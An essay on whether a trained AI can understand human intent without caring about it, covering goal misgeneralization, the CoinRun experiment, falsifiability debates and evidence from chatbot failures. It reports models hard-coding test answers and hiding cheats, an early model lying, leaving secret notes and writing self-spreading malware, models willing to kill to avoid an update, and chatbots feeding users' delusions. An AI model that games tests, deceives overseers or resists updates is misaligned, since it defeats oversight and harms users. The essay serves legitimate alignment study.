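# Can It Be Tested Whether a Trained AI Understands Human Intent Without Caring About It?

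## The argument, and what changes when goals are learned

An AI system may know what people want from it and still pursue something else. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have long distinguished how well a system predicts human wishes from what it chooses to do. In this dispute, *intent* means what the designers or users want, as opposed to what they wrote down or rewarded. *Proponents* hold that understanding intent gives a trained AI no motive to follow it. *Critics* answer that this claim is untestable in its present form, or that the evidence goes against it.

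The claim predates the systems people now argue about. It was originally about machines whose goals a programmer would type in, and that version is easier to follow.

### Goals that someone writes

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, set the argument out in September 2013. He was answering a common reassurance: a machine clever enough to be dangerous is clever enough to know what we mean, so we need only tell it to be good. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had argued along these lines that a machine unable to tell "maximise human pleasure" from "put everyone on a dopamine drip" would be too confused about the world to become powerful at all. Bensinger thought this skipped a possibility, namely that the machine gets the meaning right and is indifferent to it. In steps:

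1. A superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, can model human wishes accurately, perhaps better than the people who have them.
2. Its choices follow its utility function. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and the system takes the action that it expects to lead to the highest number.
3. Whatever it learns about human wishes goes into its predictions. The rule that scores the outcomes stays as it was.
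4. It may be able to rewrite that rule, but it judges any rewrite by the rule it already has.
5. So unless the rule already gives weight to what people meant, finding out what they meant changes nothing about what the system pursues.

Step 3 does most of the work. The argument is also conditional, since nothing in it shows that the utility function will be a bad one. For that, Bensinger leaned on the idea that a good one is very hard to write, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) had illustrated with a parable. Someone's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the would-be rescuer has a device that brings about any outcome its user can specify. The user specifies distance between the mother and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. (The device has no mind, so the parable is about how much a wish leaves out and not about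 what a machine can grasp; Yudkowsky added a note saying so in 2024, amid a quarrel over what these older texts had claimed.)

Bensinger argued that programmers cannot get around the problem by writing "do what I mean" into the utility function and letting the machine work out the rest. They have to write the goal into an early, limited system that does not yet understand the phrase, so they must spell out in code what counts as "what I mean". If they get that slightly wrong, the mature system will keep the error, even though it can recognize it as one. To get it right, they would have to solve the original problem anyway.

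### Goals that nobody writes

Developers train present-day language models instead of programming a utility function into them. They start with a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. At first the weights are random and the output is noise. The developers then run the network over an enormous body of text and have it predict each next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have given the actual next words a higher probability. People constantly write about what they want, resent and regret, so a network that gets good at predicting text also acquires a usable model of human wishes.

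The next stage is reinforcement. The model answers questions or carries out tasks, and a *grader*, which can be a person, a program or another model, scores the results. The same sort of nudging then gives more influence to whatever inside the network produced high-scoring outputs, and less to whatever produced low-scoring ones. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give the example of a circuit that makes an AI more likely to grab trash when trash is near, which training strengthens if grabbing trash scores well. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes the whole model as a mixture of policies, which are rules that map situations to actions, and reinforcement as a reweighting of that mixture.

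There is plenty of code in all this. Programmers write the nudging procedure, and often the grader too. But the grader's code fixes only what earns a score during training, and the finished network can run without it. What remains is the weights, and no line among them reads "be helpful". The chapter title that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares chose for this point in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is "Grown, Not Crafted"; *Resources for Chapter 2*, its online supplement, describes AIs as code running on computers that is nonetheless unlike handcrafted software. If such a network has a goal, the goal is an *implicit disposition*: a tendency to act in certain ways that training produced and nobody wrote down. (What else "goal" might mean is a question of its own.)

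So step 2 of the 2013 argument needs replacing with the claim that training reinforces whatever dispositions led to behaviour that scored well, and that several different dispositions can lead to the same scores. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) formalize the core of this claim in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two settings of the weights can both do well on the training data but differ on later data, and which one training arrives at depends on the network's built-in biases and partly on chance, such as the random starting weights. They stress that this can happen even when every score the grader gives is correct. A system might then understand intent and act on it throughout training, yet be disposed to bring about something different in situations that training never covered, which is the *divergence* proponents worry about.

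Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose score combines the tests its code passes with a rating from another model. They find that very different motives would earn the top score. An agent could want the score itself, which is *reward-seeking*. It could want some unrelated long-term outcome, and score well because developers deploy the systems that score well. Or it could have a collection of narrow habits that together happen to produce what the grader rewards. An agent that wants what the developers want tends to score slightly lower, because graders make mistakes, and correct code that fails a faulty test scores lower than code that passes it.

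That supports the proponents, but only partly. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that training stops well short of the highest possible score, and that the intended motive may be favoured from the start because developers can make it very salient to the model. Training may also select traits that the reward does not target, which is the subject of *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). How these factors balance out in a given model is an empirical question.

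The restatement also loses Bensinger's point about timing, which depended on programmers fixing the goal before the machine understood anything. A language model already has a working model of human wishes before the grader gives its first score, so reinforcement could in principle attach to that working model directly, and nobody would have to spell out "what I mean" in code. This seems to strengthen the critics' case, but it does not settle the matter, because reinforcement could just as well attach to the network's model of the grader. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained on labels that are always correct. The system could learn to predict either the correct label or the label the human engineer would give, because both policies are optimal in training.

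Proponents often support the argument with an analogy to evolution. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but that once people could manufacture Oreos, a small gap between what they pursued and what had helped them became a large one. One weakness of the analogy is that ancestral humans had no concept of reproductive fitness to come to care about, whereas a language model has a concept of what its developers want.

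### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration that a learned goal can differ from the rewarded one doesn't involve language. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. They trained a network by reinforcement learning on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps. The levels varied a good deal, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

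After the agent became good at the game, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The result held up when they repeated the training from different random starts. The reward was correct, since the agent had only ever been rewarded for getting the coin. But "go right" had matched "get the coin" on every training level and appears to have been easier to learn.

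Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it by chance. Their agent missed it somewhat less often, so the coin may still have influenced it slightly. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably. This is encouraging for developers, provided they know which feature of the training levels to vary.

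The same rewards can also produce different goals. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the game, a different learning algorithm received rewards only on levels with the coin at the right. It then kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information, and that agent did generalise to the coin.

The coin agent is simple by 2026 standards, but researchers still use it to describe much larger systems. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model. The right answer to its training questions was always option A, and the model learned to go by the answer's position. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the coin agent as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons. They suggest that the grader can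 have the same role as the right-hand wall, since a model may learn to pursue what the grader rewards instead of what the designers intended.

The coin agent is an example of divergence from the intended goal, but it cannot illustrate the "understands" half of the proponents' claim. It was a small network that took in pixels and put out moves, and it did not understand that anyone wanted coins.

### When an observation counts as a test

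An observation tests two hypotheses against each other to the degree that they give it different probabilities. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | hypothesis A) ÷ P(observation | hypothesis B)

Multiplying your prior odds of A over B by this ratio gives the odds you should hold afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose A is the hypothesis that the agent wants the coin, and B is the hypothesis that it wants to go right. On an ordinary training level, both predict that the agent will run right and get the coin, so the likelihood ratio when it does is 1. The ratio is still 1 after a hundred thousand such levels, so the agent's success on them gives no evidence about which goal it has. The predictions differ once the coin is moved. To use invented numbers, suppose a coin-seeker would miss the moved coin on 5 per cent of levels and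 a right-runner would miss it on 80 per cent, because a right-runner sometimes runs into the coin by chance. One missed coin then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or 1 to 16 against the coin-seeker. A few more misses would settle the question for practical purposes.

Moving the coin can show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or going right, but it can't separate "go right" from "go to the wall", because both predict a run to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different stand-in for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

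Their formal definition uses the same arithmetic. The probability that an agent is pursuing a particular reward, given its behavior, is proportional to the probability that it would behave that way if it were pursuing that reward, times the reward's prior probability. They concede that outside small examples the prior is hard to choose and the sums soon become intractable.

With language models, the difficulty comes before any calculation, because the same behaviour can fit several motives. Developers often catch models gaming a faulty test, for instance. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the post by Mallen and Shlegeris, points out that reward-seeking, a patchwork of habits and a long-term scheme can each lead to the same exploit in training, and to very different conduct afterwards. Seeing the exploit therefore barely favours any of the three over the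 others (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Good behaviour can be just as uninformative, because a model that cares about intent will be helpful in ordinary use, and so will one that understands intent and has some other reason to comply for now. Langosco and colleagues had a short list of rival goals and knew which object to move to tell them apart. It is less clear what could distinguish a caring language model from a diverging one when both explanations fit everything it does in ordinary use.

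## The charge that the restated argument cannot be tested

Some critics think the claim cannot be tested, because its proponents have put it in a form that fits whatever an AI does. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, three founders of the AI company Mechanize, made this case at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), a reply to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very unlike ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

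Barnett and colleagues think a forecast about superintelligence is only as credible as the theory behind it. This theory is about what training does to a neural network, and developers already train neural networks, so they think it should be possible to test it now. They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof, which they say would be unreasonable. But in the chapter with the main argument, they found a dialogue between two aliens, some vignettes about an imaginary company and effectively no empirical research. They conclude that if the theory makes testable predictions only about superintelligence, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has similarly urged people to drop the analogies with evolution and gather evidence about how trained systems work.

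### Cookies at the office

Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a chatbot's good manners because its developers trained it until it said friendly things. Its friendliness is therefore weak evidence about its internal state. They add that many goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly character, and that most of those goals would turn out badly if a powerful AI pursued them hard.

Barnett and colleagues reply that you could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be generous, or could be plotting to poison everyone. You could even say that most possible goals related to sharing cookies aren't generous. But without specific evidence that the coworker wants to kill people, the poisoning hypothesis is implausible, and they think the same is true of the hypothesis that today's AIs are hiding alien motives.

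They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly, yet said afterwards that their theories had been compatible with both. On this account, the theories explain data only after the fact.

Barnett had already complained about this in 2024, when he responded to a strategy statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization Yudkowsky co-founded. Several people there seemed to put the chance of AI doom this century above 80 per cent, barring a global pause, while he put it below 20. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before the disaster, and that a model of the world good enough to support such confidence should almost certainly yield some.

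The prediction must be novel, because one that everybody shares can't favour one side. Proponents sometimes get credit for foreseeing that AIs would game their rewards, but a reader discussing the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that reinforcement-learning researchers had known about this since before MIRI existed. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away from it, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around its starting point. Anyone who knew of such cases could have expected language models to exploit faulty scoring too, whatever they thought about the risk of AI catastrophe.

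The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that anyone who understands intelligence well enough to be 99 per cent sure of doom should also be able to make some precise predictions about what comes earlier. An astronomer who says an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, can also say where in the sky to look for it beforehand. 1a3orn called the absence of similar predictions from MIRI an immense red flag.

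Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether GPT-4's good sense should have changed proponents' minds. Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. A commenter then asked why he thought GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not have them. The commenter wrote that people often say practical alignment work doesn't count because it never gets the AI to actually care, and asked how they know this and "what does it even mean for that claim to be true or false?"

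The commenter also asked what knowledge of a model's inner workings would make people more likely to say "it doesn't care" when that is true than when it is false. This question applies the likelihood ratio to the people making the claim. If proponents would have said the same about a model that did care, their claim isn't evidence either way.

One respondent would accept that a whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, had real preferences, but thought the processing in GPT models was nowhere near that. They saw the dispute as an ordinary empirical disagreement and would happily offer betting odds if someone could turn it into a definite question, which nobody in the exchange had yet managed to do.

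### Three complaints

There are at least three complaints in all this, and critics often move between them without saying so.

- **The theory predicts nothing.** Whatever an AI does, the likelihood ratio is 1. The cookie argument is about this.
- **The theory predicts too late.** It has a definite consequence, namely that a powerful enough AI trained by present methods will kill us, but nobody can check it until such an AI exists. The phrase "functionally unfalsifiable" is about this.
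- **Proponents adjust the theory after each result.** It used to have consequences for systems like GPT-4, those consequences turned out false, and its defenders changed it or reinterpreted what they had said.

These charges can't all be true of the same claim. Evidence can't contradict a theory that predicts nothing, so such a theory never needs adjusting. A theory whose predictions can only be tested too late still makes predictions. If people built a superintelligence by present methods and were still flourishing alongside it a century later, everyone could see that Yudkowsky and Soares had been wrong.

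Barnett and colleagues pass over the difference between reinterpreting a claim and having made a vague one from the start. They write that proponents may have done either, and that the result is the same in both cases. But if proponents reinterpreted a claim to save it, the original claim was falsifiable, because the evidence refuted it. If the claim was always vague enough to fit anything, it was never refuted, and the fair criticism is that it never deserved much confidence.

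Revising the argument is also not a fault in itself, since researchers in every field revise theories that run into trouble. The test of a revised theory is whether it rules anything out. Changing the claim from "it won't do what we mean" to "it will do what we mean until it has the chance to do otherwise" makes it harder to test, because the new claim is compatible with all the good behaviour that the old one seemed to rule out. But the new claim still rules out a model that repeatedly passes up real chances to do otherwise.

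### Endpoints and the road to them

Proponents admit the lateness but deny that it is a defect. In his 2023 reply to Barnett, Yudkowsky wrote that "intermediate trajectories are harder to predict than endpoints". Barnett later called this a cop-out that reverses the usual pattern in forecasting, and people replying to him offered counterexamples. We can say something about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. We can be sure that Stockfish, a chess program, will beat us even though we can't predict its moves. And we can be very certain that a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay within an hour, though we can't say exactly when.

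The clearest of these examples is the atom, which has a half-life of one minute. Its chance of lasting the whole hour is one half multiplied by itself sixty times, or less than one in a billion billion. So Yudkowsky is right that an endpoint can be far more certain than the path to it. But a physicist can predict just as confidently that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, and anyone with a sample and a detector can check. The confidence about the hour comes from a law that people have tested over shorter periods. One participant noted that the climate example works the same way, since a forecast for 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. Barnett answered that chemists, for instance, have strong grounds for expecting a reaction to settle into a particular state, but that he had yet to see a compelling argument that AI development leads to one predictable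 outcome, let alone one in which everybody dies.

So 1a3orn's demand seems to me a reasonable standard for proponents, provided that it asks for probabilities and not for a detailed story of the next ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this case has a special obstacle, because engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill us, but the ideas have to work afterward. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between the two periods is so sharp. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down and yet can't take over the world, and that AIs will pass through a similar middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances and not in others. If they are right that progress will be this gradual, the theory should have consequences for the middle range, which would make it easier to test and greatly weaken the complaint that it predicts too late.

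A respondent to 1a3orn made a different objection, that falsifiability is symmetric. In the respondent's example, two people in a burning room both expect the fire to grow, but only one expects it to kill the dog. Until late in the fire they predict the same things, so neither can accuse the other of making no testable predictions. The respondent also listed things that people worried about AI had said a decade or so earlier, such as that AI would be a single general system that acts as an agent, and that companies would race to build it and neglect safety. 1a3orn thought these claims were not specific enough to MIRI to count for much, and that many of the claims that were specific to MIRI were false, such as the claim that clever algorithms would matter more than computing power.

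The symmetry is real, but the side that claims more confidence has more to justify. Someone who starts at even odds needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to 1 to reach 99 per cent confidence, and someone who starts at 10 per cent needs 891 to 1. If both sides have expected the same observations so far, those observations can't have supplied any of that evidence, and whatever confidence a proponent has must come from argument alone. The same is true of a critic who is 99 per cent sure that things will be fine.

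Argument alone can justify some concern. Another reader of Barnett and colleagues objected that many arguments about AI risk are logical, not empirical, and that there are good reasons to expect the worrying behaviour to appear only in very capable systems. On this reader's view, if a person can already work out a strategy for deceiving one's trainers, that is enough reason to be concerned that a future model might use it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify putting the probability of disaster at "99 per cent". Showing that such a strategy exists shows that a disaster is possible, but its probability depends on what training tends to produce, which can't be worked out by logic.

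### Untestable, or already refuted?

Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory can't be tested, but they also cite evidence against it. In late 2025, they wrote that millions of people use AIs every day, often for things that never came up in training, and that "we rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone". They say the theory would most naturally predict such plots.

On the face of it, this contradicts the title of their essay, since no evidence can count against an untestable theory. Turner had made the general point in the discussion of Barnett's 2024 complaint: if MIRI's researchers grew more confident because of things they saw, then they could have seen other things that would have made them less confident, and so their view was falsifiable all along. (Turner added that people sympathetic to MIRI tend to deny this.)

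The two complaints together form a dilemma. Either the theory has consequences for present models, in which case their good behaviour counts against it, or it has none, in which case present models can't support it and nobody should be confident in it. The argument is decent, though Barnett and colleagues never set it out in those words. Its strength depends on how likely it was, under the theory, that people would have caught a model plotting by now, and neither side has given that probability.

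Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catching a model plotting is 1 per cent if the critics are right and 50 per cent if the theory is. Catching none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.99, which roughly halves the odds on the theory. If the theory instead implies only a 5 per cent chance, because present models are too weak to gain anything by plotting, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.99, which lowers the odds by about 4 per cent. The evidence counts against the theory in both cases, but only slightly in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares have cited a list of AI misbehaviour as just what their theory predicts, so they have to accept that better behaviour would have counted against it, and still would.

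The force of the complaint also depends on which part of the theory it targets. The claim that understanding people's wishes doesn't supply a motive to fulfil them is conceptual. No experiment could refute it, and critics don't need to refute it, since they can grant that a con artist understands his victims perfectly well without wanting to help them. Taken alone, the claim implies nothing about how any AI will behave, but that isn't a flaw in a conceptual claim.

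The claim that correct rewards can still leave a system with the wrong goal is empirical, and the coin experiment tested it. None of the three complaints applies to it, but the claim is only that this can happen.

Proponents need the stronger claim that training large models usually produces a divergence that matters. The charge of predicting nothing has real force against this claim, because anyone who believes it should be able to name some behaviour that is likelier in a diverging model than in a caring one. The charge of adjustment also applies to it, since years of mostly helpful chatbots seem to bear on this part of the theory. The charge of lateness applies mainly to the further claim that a divergence too small to notice now would be fatal in a much more powerful system. Showing that present experiments cannot test this last claim does not show that they cannot test the others.

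### What we know about coworkers

The cookie example is persuasive because everyone agrees about the coworker, and they agree because poisoners are so rare. To use invented numbers again, suppose that one coworker in ten million is a poisoner, that a poisoner is certain to bring cookies today and that a harmless coworker has a 2 per cent chance of bringing some. Cookies are then 50 times as likely if the coworker is a poisoner as if the coworker is harmless. Seeing them lowers the odds that the coworker is harmless from about ten million to one to about 200,000 to one, so it is still reasonable to eat the cookie.

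Our confidence that the cookies were safe came entirely from the prior, meaning what we knew about coworkers before this one opened the tin. People have eaten an enormous number of shared cookies, and almost nobody has died from them. Coworkers also have brains much like our own, were children once, and would go to prison for poisoning us.

We have no comparable record for AIs that could gain a great deal by turning on us, because until recently there were none. We can't rely on empathy either. As *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out, the less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a given case. And nobody trained the coworker by scoring thousands of attempts at seeming nice. A closer comparison might be a job applicant who has done ten thousand practice interviews. The applicant could well be nice, and the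 practice might even have helped with that, but a charming interview wouldn't tell you much about whether they were.

This weakens the analogy, but the proponents need a prior too. They usually argue that most goals that would make an AI act friendly are bad ones. The cookie example does work against that argument, since most conceivable reasons for sharing cookies may be sinister and it doesn't matter. Turner objects more generally that such counting arguments are invalid unless they are grounded in the network's prior, its built-in tendency to learn some things more readily than others. Because of that tendency, training can nearly always produce the same goal even if it is one of a million possible goals.

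Barnett and colleagues suggest that a better prior might come from human upbringing. Evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, whereas the procedure that trains a network adjusts every weight directly, which they think makes training more like an upbringing. If someone is raised in a culture where everybody regards lending money at interest as immoral, you can predict with high reliability that they will too. A reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that adjusting every weight does not amount to controlling it, because the adjustments follow a simple scoring rule, which developers choose largely by seeing what works. The upbringing comparison also depends on whether a network resembles a human brain in the relevant way, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. Turner also prefers human learning within a lifetime to evolution as an analogy, but considers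 experiments on language models more relevant than either.

We have one advantage in testing a model that we don't have with a coworker, which is that we can run it through the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed. Ordinary use is a poor substitute for this, even when it is as varied as Barnett and colleagues say. New situations help only if they differ in the respect that matters, as the levels with the moved coin did.

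## The reply that unusual conditions reveal what an AI cares about

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an AI that wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both be helpful most of the time. They say that telling them apart requires looking at *edge cases*, situations unlike ordinary use in which the two might act differently.

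Although not stated formally, the prediction is roughly that a diverging model put in a strange or high-pressure situation will fairly often do things it would call wrong if asked. That the model would call them wrong matters because it rules out ignorance. We learn nothing about a chatbot's motives if it recommends a dangerous dose of a drug because it has the number wrong, but we might if it can tell you that the dose is dangerous and recommends it anyway.

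Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a thorough search of edge cases would turn up such conduct in 60 per cent of diverging models and 20 per cent of caring ones. Finding it would then triple the odds of divergence, and finding none would halve them (0.4 ÷ 0.8). The figure for caring models is above zero because caring doesn't guarantee good conduct. A caring nurse at the end of a double shift may snap at a patient while knowing that it's wrong. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the figure for caring models, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate.

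People who make this reply count a chatbot's lapses as evidence of what it cares about but discount its friendliness. This is mostly fair, even if it may look like a double standard, because training pushes models towards friendliness and many lapses happen despite that push.

### Six cases

Their evidence is a list of six cases, mostly from 2025:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. The testers, from Apollo Research, had given it instructions that invited this sort of reasoning. Anthropic said that extreme acts were rare and hard to elicit in the released version, but still more common than in earlier models.
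- In a fictional scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models from several companies showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill someone to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding problems, for instance by returning the exact values that the tests expected. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
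- Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, produced antisemitic rants and called itself "MechaHitler".
- An update in April 2025 made ChatGPT so flattering that its developer, OpenAI, was rolling out fixes within three days.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, and some of those users ended up in psychiatric hospitals.

Some of these cases fit the prediction better than others. The flattery appeared in everyday conversations, so revealing it took no unusual conditions. Grok may have followed its instructions too closely. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K.'s line-by-line reply to Barnett and colleagues, traces its behavior to a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) that reportedly told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

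The scenarios with blackmail and killing fit better. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) point out in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that models in such tests acknowledged the ethical constraints and then broke them. But researchers invented those situations, and a model could have taken them for a story. The delusion cases are the best of the six to examine closely because they involved real people who weren't trying to trick anyone.

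### A chatbot that encourages a delusion

When asked whether it should encourage someone's delusions, ChatGPT answers that it shouldn't and explains how to avoid doing so. But in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page of the supplement from August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares collect press reports of ChatGPT encouraging delusions. It told a mechanic that he was "the spark bearer" and had brought it to life. It convinced a woman who had been managing her schizophrenia that the diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication.

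The most useful case is Allan Brooks, whom one chatbot had drawn into a delusion. He got out of it partly by asking a second chatbot, which had not been part of the earlier conversation and quickly identified the first one's claims as baseless. Journalists at the *New York Times* then tested whether the second chatbot could make the same mistake, and it did. The same model that recognised a delusion in another chatbot's conversation could therefore encourage one in its own.

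Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a man called John, who agrees that flattering people who are close to psychosis makes them worse, but flatters his friends who are close to psychosis anyway. They say nobody should give John a great deal of power, whatever his reasons are. That is sensible, but we need to know his reasons to learn what he cares about. He might be cruel, he might badly want people to like him, or he might get carried away in company and forget what he said earlier.

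ChatGPT doesn't seem to be motivated by a plan to spread psychosis. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when a hedge fund manager fell under its influence, it didn't try to get him to pay vulnerable people to talk to it. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a more mundane cause, which is that a model trained to appear kind may learn to agree with people when it should challenge them. The paper also compares models' self-ratings with documented failures, and finds that models that rate themselves careful and obedient have overridden their operators' explicit instructions. These self-ratings are weaker evidence than the Brooks case, because a model can learn to describe itself as careful without knowing what care requires in a given situation.

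### Forgetting, fiction or another drive

Yudkowsky and Soares mention two explanations for ChatGPT's behavior with psychotic users. It may know how to treat a psychotic person when asked, but have trouble accessing that knowledge six hours into a conversation with one. Or it may be driven by something other than friendliness, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat rhythm in the user's replies. In that case, they suspect its drives are a mixture too peculiar for anyone to guess, and they admit that they are speculating.

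Another possibility is that a model still has the rule against encouraging delusions but misjudges what kind of conversation it is in. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) read the reasoning text that a large Qwen model produced before its replies. The model often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the narrative it was "alive" through the user's love.

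These explanations predict different things. Suppose you stop the model partway through the long conversation, just before it replies, and have it write down whether the user is unwell and what a good reply would be. If the problem was forgetting, the model will either answer wrongly or answer correctly and then behave well. If it mistook the conversation for fiction, telling it that the user believes every word should help. If it answers correctly, knows that the user is serious and still encourages the delusion, some other drive is the better explanation.

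Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this experiment in *Lost in Delusion*. They based 30 fictional users on 40 real cases and had a language model play them in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. Each user came in two versions, one distressed and the other equally distressed but also deluded. Both versions ended up talking about self-harm or harming others.

When the researchers had the chatbots assess the user's distress before replying, the delusion made little difference to the assessments. In the last four turns, the chatbots reported moderate distress at least 93.6 per cent of the time without a delusion and at least 88.1 per cent with one. The delusion affected their replies much more. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed the user towards help in 37.2 per cent of those turns without a delusion and in 8.3 per cent with one.

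Putting the assessment directly into the instructions for the reply did not fix the problem either. Among the four open models, when the user was only distressed, including the assessment cut the odds of a more harmful reply to 0.36 times what they were without it. With a delusion, that figure rises by a factor of 2.69 to 0.97, which is practically no improvement. This counts against the simplest version of the forgetting explanation, because the relevant fact was in the model's instructions.

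But a model can recognise that someone is distressed without recognising that they are deluded, and the models differed in how well they recognised delusions. OLMo-3-7B missed 80 per cent of the deluded messages when asked to look for them, so ignorance may explain much of its behaviour. Qwen3-30B was far better at spotting delusions, yet in ordinary conversation it too confirmed them in more than half of its replies. The only prompt that significantly reduced such confirmation under delusional framing asked the model to assess the delusion and then draft a recommendation for how to reply. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the models can respond well but don't treat a delusion as a cue to do so. This supports a subtler version of the forgetting explanation, in which the model has the relevant knowledge but nothing in the conversation prompts it to use it.

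They also found that the longer a chatbot had gone along with a deluded user's premises, the less likely it was to intervene (a correlation of −0.44). With users who were only distressed, the correlation was weakly positive. A habit of continuing whatever story is under way would produce this pattern. Such a habit is an implicit disposition that conflicts with what the developers want, but it is very different from wanting people to be deluded.

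A better test would have a model judge its own draft in the middle of the conversation and then decide whether to send it, which neither study did. If the model repeatedly called its draft harmful to this particular user and sent it anyway, it would be hard to attribute this to forgetfulness.

### Did the failures go away?

Two of the six chatbots that Aquilina and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies. Moore and colleagues took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people whom chatbots had harmed, and had newer models write the next reply at each point. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's false belief, in 15.6 per cent of its replies, compared with about 50 per cent for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 helped users towards harm less than 1 per cent of the time. But every model tested still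 showed some of the behaviours the researchers were looking for.

The models behaved worse in longer conversations, as the edge-case prediction would suggest. With 350 more messages of history, they failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent. Moore and colleagues found that each extra 100 messages added about 4 percentage points of delusional behaviour, even after allowing for the models copying earlier bad replies. However, the new models were continuing conversations in which another chatbot had already behaved badly, and they might never have got into that position by themselves.

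In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they expected companies to reduce the problem with patches without fixing the underlying cause. The rates at which models encouraged delusions did later fall. But Barnett and colleagues would have expected this too, since they hold that models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became more controllable because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them. The fall is therefore weak evidence for either side. It would be more informative to know whether the training that reduced the encouragement of delusions also improved conduct in unrelated edge cases. If the underlying cause remains, new failures should keep appearing in situations that companies haven't patched.

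### Alien, human or only unintended

Barnett and colleagues deny that any of the six cases supports the theory, because the behaviours are all "distinctly human, not alien". They point out that Hitler was a real person. A theory that AIs have human drives would explain the cases better than a theory that they have alien drives. They also say that the behaviours are rare, and that most chatbots are no more antisemitic than most people. They argue that if we would accept superintelligent humans, we should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

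The point about rarity is weaker than it looks, because the prediction implies that failures will be rare overall, as edge cases are. If one conversation in 10,000 is of the dangerous kind and a model fails in half of those, it fails in one conversation in 20,000, and nearly all its users will find it pleasant. The relevant measure is how often it fails within the edge cases. For delusions, the two studies found rates from almost nothing to more than half, depending on the model.

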